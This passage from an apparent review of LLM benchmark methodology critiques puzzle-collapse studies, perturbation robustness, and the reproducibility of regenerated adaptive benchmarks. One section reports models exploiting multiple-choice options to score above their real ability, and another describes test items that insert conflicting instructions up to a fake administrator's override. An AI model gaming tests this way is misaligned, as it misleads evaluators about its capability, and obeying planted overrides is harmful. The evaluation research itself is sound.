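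The revised paper counters that the first wrong move typically comes within the first 100 moves on ten-disk puzzles, which take about 1,000. This is good evidence against an output limit as the cause of the failures, but it would also happen if a model made occasional slips. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which is the success rate of a model that makes one mistake per 150 moves on average. The table shows how such a model would do on puzzles of other sizes.

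| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |

A steady slip rate therefore produces an apparent collapse at about nine disks, where DeepSeek-R1 collapsed. At that rate, half of all attempts would go wrong within about 104 moves, however long the puzzle. The fit isn't perfect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all five-disk puzzles, so slips probably become more common as disks are added.

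Shojaee and colleagues tested the role of randomness by running DeepSeek-R1 at *temperature zero*, where it always picks the most probable next token. Its accuracy collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks. This rules out unlucky random draws as the main cause, but accumulated mistakes could still be the cause, because the most probable move can be wrong.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, but acknowledged that there were too few trials for a firm result. The program is a textbook exercise, so writing it shows that a model knows the method, not that it can carry out thousands of steps without error. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to test whether models can execute a procedure themselves.

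The control that supplies the model with an algorithm is weaker than it looks. The recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi specifies every move, so the model only has to execute it. For Checker Jumping, the supplied algorithm is to try possible moves and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still has to search for the solution. The lack of improvement on that puzzle is therefore unsurprising.

### Replies about unsolvable and unclear puzzles

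Lawsen's most damaging objection concerns River Crossing. The larger puzzles used a boat that held three people, which makes them unsolvable with six or more pairs. The original experiment counted every attempt at these unsolvable puzzles as a failure. The revised paper leaves them out, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

The correction removes invalid data but doesn't explain the rest of the River Crossing results. Models mostly failed with only three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong around the fourth move. A model that averages one error per 150 moves would complete 11 moves correctly about 93% of the time, so the length of the solution can't be the cause here.

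The models may have misunderstood the rule. In a sample of its work on the two-pair puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the constraint was "not clear to me". It then reported a violation after both actors had crossed and left both agents behind, which the rule allows. Shojaee and colleagues present this as a failure to understand constraints, but awkward wording could equally explain it. Testing several phrasings of the rule would help to distinguish the two explanations. Shojaee and colleagues also suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, in which case unfamiliarity would be part of the explanation.

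Lawsen quotes Blocks World instructions that ask for the minimum sequence of moves, although the checker accepted any valid sequence. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the instructions faced a harder task than the one the experiment scored. The revised paper's prompt asks only for a sequence of moves.

### Perturbations with a measured severity

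The Apple experiments mostly assumed how severe a change was. Golsefid instead measured it after generating each variant. The study starts from the GSM-Symbolic seed questions and applies seven families of perturbation at five levels. A program compares the new text with the old and calculates

severity = 1 − 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. Adding 200 irrelevant characters to a 200-character problem gives 1 − 400/600, or 0.33. If the generator aimed for level three but the text changed only enough for level two, the program records level two.

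This measures how much the text changed, not how hard the question became. Swapping "more" for "fewer" would score about 0.02 but could reverse the answer. The validity gates are supposed to reject such changes, so the measure's reliability depends on how well they work. Two families use other scales. The program grades conflicting instructions by how explicit they are, from "perhaps" to a fake administrator's override, and the levels for unanswerable questions are five different kinds of question.

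The table gives accuracy on the unchanged questions, followed by stability, Golsefid's term for a weighted accuracy in which larger changes to the text count more.

| Questions | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrased | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| With typing errors | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
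| Reformatted | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| With irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| With harmless padding | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| With conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |
| Made unanswerable | 69.5% | 66.2% | 70.9% | 76.8% |

Golsefid also reports a *collapse point*, the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its own baseline. The two stronger models do not collapse under the first five kinds of change. GPT-4o mini collapses at level one with irrelevant sentences and level three with padding, while Phi-4-mini collapses only with typing errors, at level two. A weakness profile should record differences like these, which a single average would hide.

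All four models' accuracy collapses under conflicting instructions, but this is less clearly a failure of reasoning. If a question ends with an order to ignore the figures and use others, the test still expects the original answer. A model that obeys the order may be doing what the user appears to want. Such items measure which instructions a model prioritizes, and people might disagree about the right choice.

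For unanswerable questions, a model succeeds by refusing or pointing out the problem. Models did so for 92–95% of questions with missing information. When the premise was impossible (an invented example is a baker who sells 120 of his 96 rolls), Phi-4-mini did so for 47% of questions and the other three models for only 7–8%. Models were instructed to give a final number in a fixed format, which may have discouraged objections, but this can't be the whole explanation because the same prompt did not stop them from objecting to missing information. GPT-4o mini, one of the four models under test, judged these answers, and nobody has checked its judgments against people's.

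Combined accuracy across the families falls sharply at level five, from 98% at baseline to 65% for o4-mini. Most of this drop comes from the impossible premises, which are all at that level. It reflects a change in the kind of question and is weak evidence of how accuracy changes as a perturbation gets stronger.

### Answer options that raise the score

Test formats can also make a model look better than it is. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on the same questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the gap was larger for reasoning models.

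Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap. If a model solves 60% of questions without options and guesses the rest from four choices, it should score 70%. If it scores 90%, the extra 20 points come from using the options in some other way. Raman and colleagues call this excess *exploitation*. Some of it could come from the model picking the option nearest to its own slightly wrong answer, but they found this in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

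Models could beat guessing when they saw the options without the question. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, beat it by 13 points. To test how much the models relied on seeing the right answer, the researchers replaced one option in every question with "No other option is correct". This replaced the right answer in a quarter of the four-option questions. When models saw only the options, the lead of reasoning models over other models fell from 12.6 points to 5.3.

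The size of the effect is uncertain because the two formats are not scored equally strictly. A program graded the free-text answers, requiring matching numbers or formulas and penalising answers with too many wrong digits. Any correct answer that the program failed to recognise would widen the gap. Checking an answer against the options is also a legitimate skill, though people who use a chatbot rarely supply a list that contains the right answer.

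Harder options did not reliably solve the problem. Raman and colleagues compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and found that two Mistral models gained more from the options on MMLU-Pro. They recommend that models reason before they see the options, and that researchers report reasoning and selection separately. In an adaptive search, multiple choice could hide a weakness that written answers would expose. If the old test is multiple choice and the new one requires written answers, the change in format can also make a model appear weaker, as in AutoBencher's comparison with MMLU.

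### Controls that separate the explanations

None of the experiments on school mathematics or puzzles described here gave the perturbed items to people, which is the most informative control they lack. If a tenth of adults also subtract the small kiwis, the clause misleads readers in general, and a model that makes the same mistake a tenth of the time has no special weakness.

Whether a drop in accuracy could easily be chance depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which the total scores don't show. Suppose a model solves 87 of 100 original questions and 79 of 100 variants. If ten answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, chance would produce an imbalance at least that large about 4% of the time. If 20 became wrong and 12 became right, the drop is still eight points, but chance would produce one that large about 20% of the time. Asking the unchanged questions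 twice shows how many answers change without any perturbation.

A program should confirm that every puzzle has a solution before it is used to test a model. River Crossing with six pairs has 8,192 possible positions, because each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either of two banks. A computer can search them all in well under a second.

Testing a model both with and without code execution distinguishes whether it knows a method from whether it can carry out the method by hand. Which score matters depends on the use. A developer whose product can run code has little reason to worry if the model miscopies the 200th move of a puzzle.

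A single variant may contain an unlucky number or phrase, like the fraction 2/7 in the juggling problem. Testing ten versions of each item shows whether the model lacks the skill or is tripped up by the wording. This matters most when a search has kept a rewording because the model failed it, since that rewording needs to be compared with new versions that weren't selected this way.

The table applies these controls to the main claims.

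| Claim | Does it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers lower accuracy | Not established for most models | Drops of a few points, from only 100 original questions |
| An irrelevant clause lowers accuracy | Yes, for the 2024 models | The drops are far larger than chance, but people might make some of the same mistakes |
| Models fail the Tower of Hanoi beyond a certain size | Yes, when they must list every move | A steady rate of small slips would produce the same pattern |
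| Models fail River Crossing with six or more pairs | No | The puzzles have no solution |
| Models fail River Crossing with three pairs | Yes, for the 2025 models | The cause is open, and unclear wording is a candidate |
| Stronger models withstand rewording and irrelevant text | Yes, for two models on school mathematics | The evidence comes from 100 seed questions |
| Answer options inflate scores | Yes | The exact size depends on how strictly the program marks written answers |
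| Models do not genuinely reason | No | Memorisation, slips and unclear items can produce the same failures |

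## Repeated generation: whether a regenerated benchmark gives the same result

Developers can retest, audit and perturb the items a search has found, but these checks don't show what a second run of the whole search would find. That run may produce entirely new items, so a claimed weakness is only convincing if it also appears on different items.

### What differs between runs

The same prompt leads to different questions even if nobody edits it, because the generator picks its words partly at random. *BenchBench* runs the models that write questions at a temperature of 0.8, which makes their output fairly random, and the models that answer them at zero.

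Companies also update their models without notice or withdraw them, so *SSP-Bench* lists the exact identifiers of the commercial models it used in March and April 2026. The list shows that "GPT-5" in its results is the smaller GPT-5 mini and "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5. But most of the identifiers, such as "openai/gpt-4o", contain no date, so a later user who calls the same name may get a different version.

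The *SSP-Bench* program searches Wikipedia again on every run instead of storing the articles, so an edit to an article can change a question or its answer key.

Judges are another source of variation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same 95 tasks from LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use online tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of this variation comes from the model's own attempts and some from the judge, which writes new marking criteria for every task on each run. The observed standard deviation is close to the roughly 4.7 points expected if the model had an independent 69% chance of passing each task.

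Small differences can also build up in an adaptive search. Suppose a target's true accuracy is 70% on one topic and 76% on another, and the generator writes 50 questions on each. About a fifth of the time, the easier topic will score lower, and the next round will start from it. After several rounds, two runs may be exploring unrelated subjects.

The experiments by Yoa and colleagues suggest that the adaptive steps increase the variation. They built their test four times, each time using a different model to write, attempt and check the problems. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 83% to 94% on the four sets of easy starting problems, but from 44% to 72% on the final versions. Because one model filled all three roles each time, it is unclear which role caused the divergence.

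### The same items, the same score or the same ranking

"Reproducible" can mean that a second run gives the same items, the same scores or the same ranking of models. A test can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

Reproducing a benchmark's exact items usually requires storing them. A rule-based program can recreate its items from a recorded random seed, but a language model behind a commercial service generally can't. Asking a model the same items again is also a weak test of a benchmark. One model's score on *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, varied by less than half a point across three runs with different random seeds. The paper warns against using this figure to compare models, because it leaves out the larger uncertainty from the choice of items.

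Getting the same score on new items is harder. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests how well models build benchmarks, measures scores and rankings separately because a generated test can keep the models in order while shifting all their scores or narrowing the gaps between them. It also separates pairs of models that were available during construction from pairs that include a new one. If a generator receives feedback from a panel of models, the ranking may be stable only for those models.

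In the safety test in *SSP-Bench*, changing the judge moved the scores a lot but changed the ranking of models only a little. On average, the models handled 75% of harmful prompts safely under the main judge and 96% under a second judge. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.865. *Kendall's τ* is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. However, GPT-4o's safety rate was 42% under one judge and 93% under the other, which would lead to very different decisions about whether to use it.

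A search for weaknesses also depends on verdicts about single items, which are less stable than rankings. In *ComplexIF* (2026), an instruction-following test, three judges ranked 14 models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But even the two judges that agreed most gave different verdicts on about one item in 18. Since around 90% of the items passed, roughly 30% of the failures recorded by one judge were passes for the other. A search that keeps only failures would build noticeably different sets depending on which of the two judges it used.

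A developer who wants to repair a model most needs to know whether a second search finds the same weakness. A stable ranking of 24 models doesn't show this, because the ranking could stay the same while each search finds different weak topics.

### Repeating the whole process

*SSP-Bench* ran its generation process three times for each of four tests and compared the resulting rankings. Its stability score is (1 + τ) / 2, which, if there are no ties, is the share of model pairs that two runs put in the same order. With 24 models there are 276 pairs.

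| Test | What a good model does | Stability | Pairs that swap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Declines or safely handles harmful requests | 0.966 | About 9 |
| Hallucination | Avoids wrong answers to factual questions | 0.868 | About 36 |
| Over-refusal | Answers harmless questions that sound risky | 0.927 | About 20 |
| Privacy | Withholds personal details found in a document | 0.978 | About 6 |

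The privacy result is the least surprising, because a program, not a model, writes that test's items by filling in fixed templates. The hallucination test is the least stable, probably because the models' scores are so close. Fifteen of the 24 models score between 89% and 93%. The decimals in their scores are consistent with a test of about 1,280 questions. With that many questions, chance typically moves each score by 0.8 points, so some models would swap places even if the generator worked perfectly.

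The safety result is harder to trust because Google's Gemma-3-27B has a safety rate of 85.5% in the main results but 13.5% in the comparison of judges, although both figures come from the main judge. Among the models that appear in both lists, it ranks ahead of seven in the main results and last in the comparison. The figures may come from different versions of the items. If so, at least one model's rank depended heavily on the version, despite the stability score of 0.966.

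Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, repeated generation more often but with a simpler generator. Their generator is a rule-based program that writes conversations in which new facts support or overturn an earlier conclusion, and it computes the right answer at each step. They generated the easier items with 20 different seeds and tested eight models on each set. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that recurs from one set to the next, was 0.949.

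That is a good result for a test that doesn't adapt to the target model, but it partly reflects how different the models were. In the main experiment, average accuracy ranged from 46% to over 78%, and even a fairly noisy test can separate models that far apart. For three of the eight models, the standard deviation across draws was at least 4% of the average score in one or both kinds of task. That is about three points for a model that scores 80%, so two models three points apart could easily swap ranks.

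Yoa and colleagues also report that their adaptive method is stable across repeated generation, but their experiment can't establish this. They added 50 problems per task in each round, up to 1,000, and tested GPT-4o mini on the growing set. Each set contained all the earlier ones, so the score was bound to stabilize. GPT-4o mini also wasn't the model the search targeted. A better test would run the search from scratch several times against the same target and compare the weaknesses found.

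Comparing a benchmark with its regenerated version requires a baseline, because model rankings can change even without regeneration. *BenchBrowser* (2026) provides one by drawing two random subsets of the same size from an existing benchmark and comparing how they rank the models. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), random halves of WinoGrande ranked models with a correlation of 0.943, so a regenerated half-size test with a correlation of 0.94 would be about as good as a fresh half of the original. *Benchmark^2* (2026) calls a test's stability high if τ averages above 0.7 across 100 resamplings of its items. But resampling existing items can't detect whether a generator writes different kinds of questions from one run to the next.

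### Changing the generator

Replacing the generator is a harder test than running it again. *RankJudge* (2026) tests 21 models as judges, asking each to pick which of two conversations contains a planted flaw and to identify the flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the original conversations and came second in the ranking. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third. The other 19 models stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979.

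Each generator did better on items it had written, so this bias runs in the opposite direction from filter bias. If one model both writes the items and is the target, the two biases may partly cancel, and neither would be visible in the final score.

Other tests show smaller or less consistent effects. *DevBench* (2026) used three generators for its programming questions and found no significant advantage for models from the same company as the generator. *EpiQAL* (2026) regenerated a sample of its epidemiology questions with a stronger model from a different company and found that scores changed more than rankings.

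| Benchmark | Generators compared | Rank correlation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RankJudge* | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.979, without these two | Each generator ranked much higher on its own items |
| *DevBench* | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 | At least 0.91 | No clear advantage for any company's models |
| *EpiQAL*, recall questions | Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.86 | Average score rose from 77% to 88% |
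| Yoa and colleagues, final problems | GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | About 0.63 | GPT-4o fell from a tie for second to tenth of 12 |

The only adaptive test in the table has the lowest correlation, calculated here from the published scores. One example isn't enough to show that adaptation caused this, especially since several models were nearly tied on the GPT-4o set. The *EpiQAL* figure is also uncertain, since it comes from only 50 articles, and the paper calls the check preliminary.

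Two rankings can correlate highly even when one model's position changes in a way that matters. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), another test of tool use, found that models had almost no average advantage on tasks written by their own model families. But GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest. Removing each model's own-family tasks left the ranking nearly unchanged, with a correlation of 0.997, but GLM-5.1 fell from a clear second place to level with third. Two other models did almost 20 points worse on their own family's tasks, so chance or differences in subject may explain part of these gaps.

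### Changing the filter models

*SSP-Bench* also tested the effect of the filter models, whose failures guide its generator. Replacing the usual three small open models with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash produced a safety test that ranked the evaluated models almost as before (τ = 0.928). The hallucination rankings agreed even more closely (τ = 0.969), although the two runs shared no questions.

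The three commercial models were also among those being tested, so a bias against filter models could have lowered their ranking. Leaving them out barely changed the agreement on hallucination, which was then 0.970. This is probably because the panel only steers the generator away from questions that are too easy or too hard. It doesn't keep just the questions that a particular model fails, so the result may not apply to a search against a single target.

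Changing the filter models disturbed the hallucination ranking less than rerunning the process with nothing changed, which gave an average τ of only 0.736. This seems odd, but the comparison of panels probably used all of the roughly 4,700 questions from each run, while the finished test contains about 1,280. Using more questions reduces noise, which may affect this test's ranking more than the choice of panel does.

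### Comparing models that took different tests

Suppose model A scores 40% on questions found by searching for A's weaknesses, and model B scores 55% on questions found by searching for B's. A may be weaker, or the search against A may have found harder questions.

*Cross-testing* means giving both models both sets. The table shows two invented outcomes, each consistent with the original 40% and 55%.

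| | A on A's set | A on B's set | B on A's set | B on B's set | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 40% | 80% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 52.5% |
| Case 2 | 40% | 45% | 85% | 55% | 42.5% | 70% |

A is ahead in case 1 and B is ahead in case 2. The averages are fair only if both searches were equally effective at exploiting their targets. If the search against A ran for more rounds, A's score drops more on the set generated against it, and its average is too low.

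Testing a third model that neither search targeted can correct for this. Suppose that in case 1, model C scores 45% on A's set and 60% on B's set, so B's set is 15 points easier. A's 80% on B's set and B's 50% on A's set don't include the penalty, because each model is taking the other's test. Of the 30-point gap between them, 15 points come from the easier set, so A's lead is about 15 points, twice the 7.5-point lead in the averages. This calculation assumes that a one-point difference means the same everywhere on the scale, which becomes unreliable near 0% or 100%. Using several outside models is also safer, since C may be unusually weak on one of the sets.

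The number of answers needed for cross-testing grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models with 500 items each need 5,000 answers if each takes only its own set, and 50,000 if each takes them all. *BenchBench* used cross-testing with six to eight models writing tests and ten to 12 answering them, for a total of about 152,000 graded answers.

*Anchor items* are a shared block that every model answers along with its own set. A block of 200 items would add 2,000 answers for the ten models, compared with 45,000 for full cross-testing. If A scores 70% on the anchors and B scores 62%, A's 40% on its own set is 30 points below its anchor score, while B's 55% is only seven points below. That suggests that A's set targets a deeper weakness, though a larger share of wrong answer keys in A's set would have the same effect. The anchors also allow A and B to be compared directly, but only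 roughly, because chance typically moves the difference between two such scores by nearly five points.

Anchor items must not come from a search against any of the models being compared, and even ordinary items can favour one group of models. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looked for items that gave particular model families an unexpected advantage, then repeated the analysis on models from different owners. Between 31.5% and 38.5% of the most uneven fifth of items were in that fifth again, compared with 20% expected by chance. The anchor set should therefore be large and varied enough that a few such items don't decide the result.

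### Versions, leaks and repeatability

Benchmark builders manage changes to their items in several ways, each with a different tradeoff between protecting the items and letting others repeat the test.

| Practice | Example | What others can repeat | Protection against leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, numbered release | SWE-bench Verified | The exact test | None once the items are public |
| Dated releases with new items | LiveBench, LiveCodeBench | Each release, once its items are public | Good while the items are newer than the training data |
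| Rounds | Dynabench | Each finished round | Good until a round has been public for a while |
| Private seeds | A rule-based generator with a hidden seed | The exact test, once the seed is public | Good for the items, weak for the type of question |

Frozen releases are the easiest to repeat, but correcting one creates a new test. For example, scores for all models rose on the revised FrontierMath, so every score has to be reported with its version number.

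LiveBench regularly adds new questions, many based on recent material. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so a tester can use only problems that appeared after a model's training data ends. With dated releases, a harder batch of questions looks like a decline in the models. Rerunning some older models on each new release solves this, as model C did, but it fails if a company has withdrawn those models. Open models are better for this because anyone can keep a copy.

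Dynabench's rounds have the same problem in a stronger form, since a drop between rounds may only reflect a stronger filter model.

Private seeds let a rule-based generator produce fresh items that the builder can later reveal for checking. If the generator is public, a laboratory can still train on items it generates itself, so a high score may reflect only practice on that type of question. Private seeds don't suit items written by a language model.

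For adaptive tests, the best compromise is probably to store every item, keep the set private while it is in use and publish it when a new one replaces it. Even then, a commercial model's developer may see the questions, because they pass through the company's servers. Leaks matter less if a developer wants to diagnose and repair one model and doesn't plan to use the score again. The priority then is to keep the items so that others can check whether the weakness was real.

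### What to record

A score from an adaptive test means little without a record of how the test was generated. A Bloom score, for example, needs to be reported with its seed file.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the generator, filter models and judge, with dates of use and settings | A model's name may later refer to a different version |
| All prompts, and the version of any tool that runs them | A small change in instructions can redirect the search |
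| Random seeds | They make the rule-based steps repeatable |
| Copies of the source documents | Web pages change |
| Every item, including rejected items and those the target got right | Others can check the selection and calculate unfiltered scores |
| The number of rounds and the stopping rule | They affect how far below its usual level the target scores |

*AutoSciBench* (2026), which has AI agents build scientific tests, records the models, the reasoning effort and a one-hour limit for each stage, but leaves temperature and token limits at the defaults of the command-line tools. Anyone repeating the experiment also needs to know which version of those tools was used, because an update can change the defaults.

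When the source documents are stored, other researchers can change one part of the process at a time. For *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a test of industrial knowledge, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 300 new items from 100 of the texts that Qwen-Plus had used for the original test. Both sets used the same texts and template, so differences between them can't come from the documents.

A benchmark report should state why items were rejected as well as how many. *RankJudge* started with 1,200 pairs of conversations and ended with 652. Automatic quality checks removed 379, and people removed 17. The other 152 were removed based on the tested models' answers, either because all the models gave the same verdict or because the pairs were among the hardest 5%. Removing the hardest pairs is reasonable because they were more likely to have faulty labels. But which pairs are removed depends on which models take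 part, so adding a model can change the test for all the others.

The stopping rule can determine the score almost entirely. If a search continues until the target's accuracy falls below 50%, a strong model and a weak one will both finish just under 50%. They would differ in the number of rounds needed, perhaps two for the weak model and 12 for the strong one.
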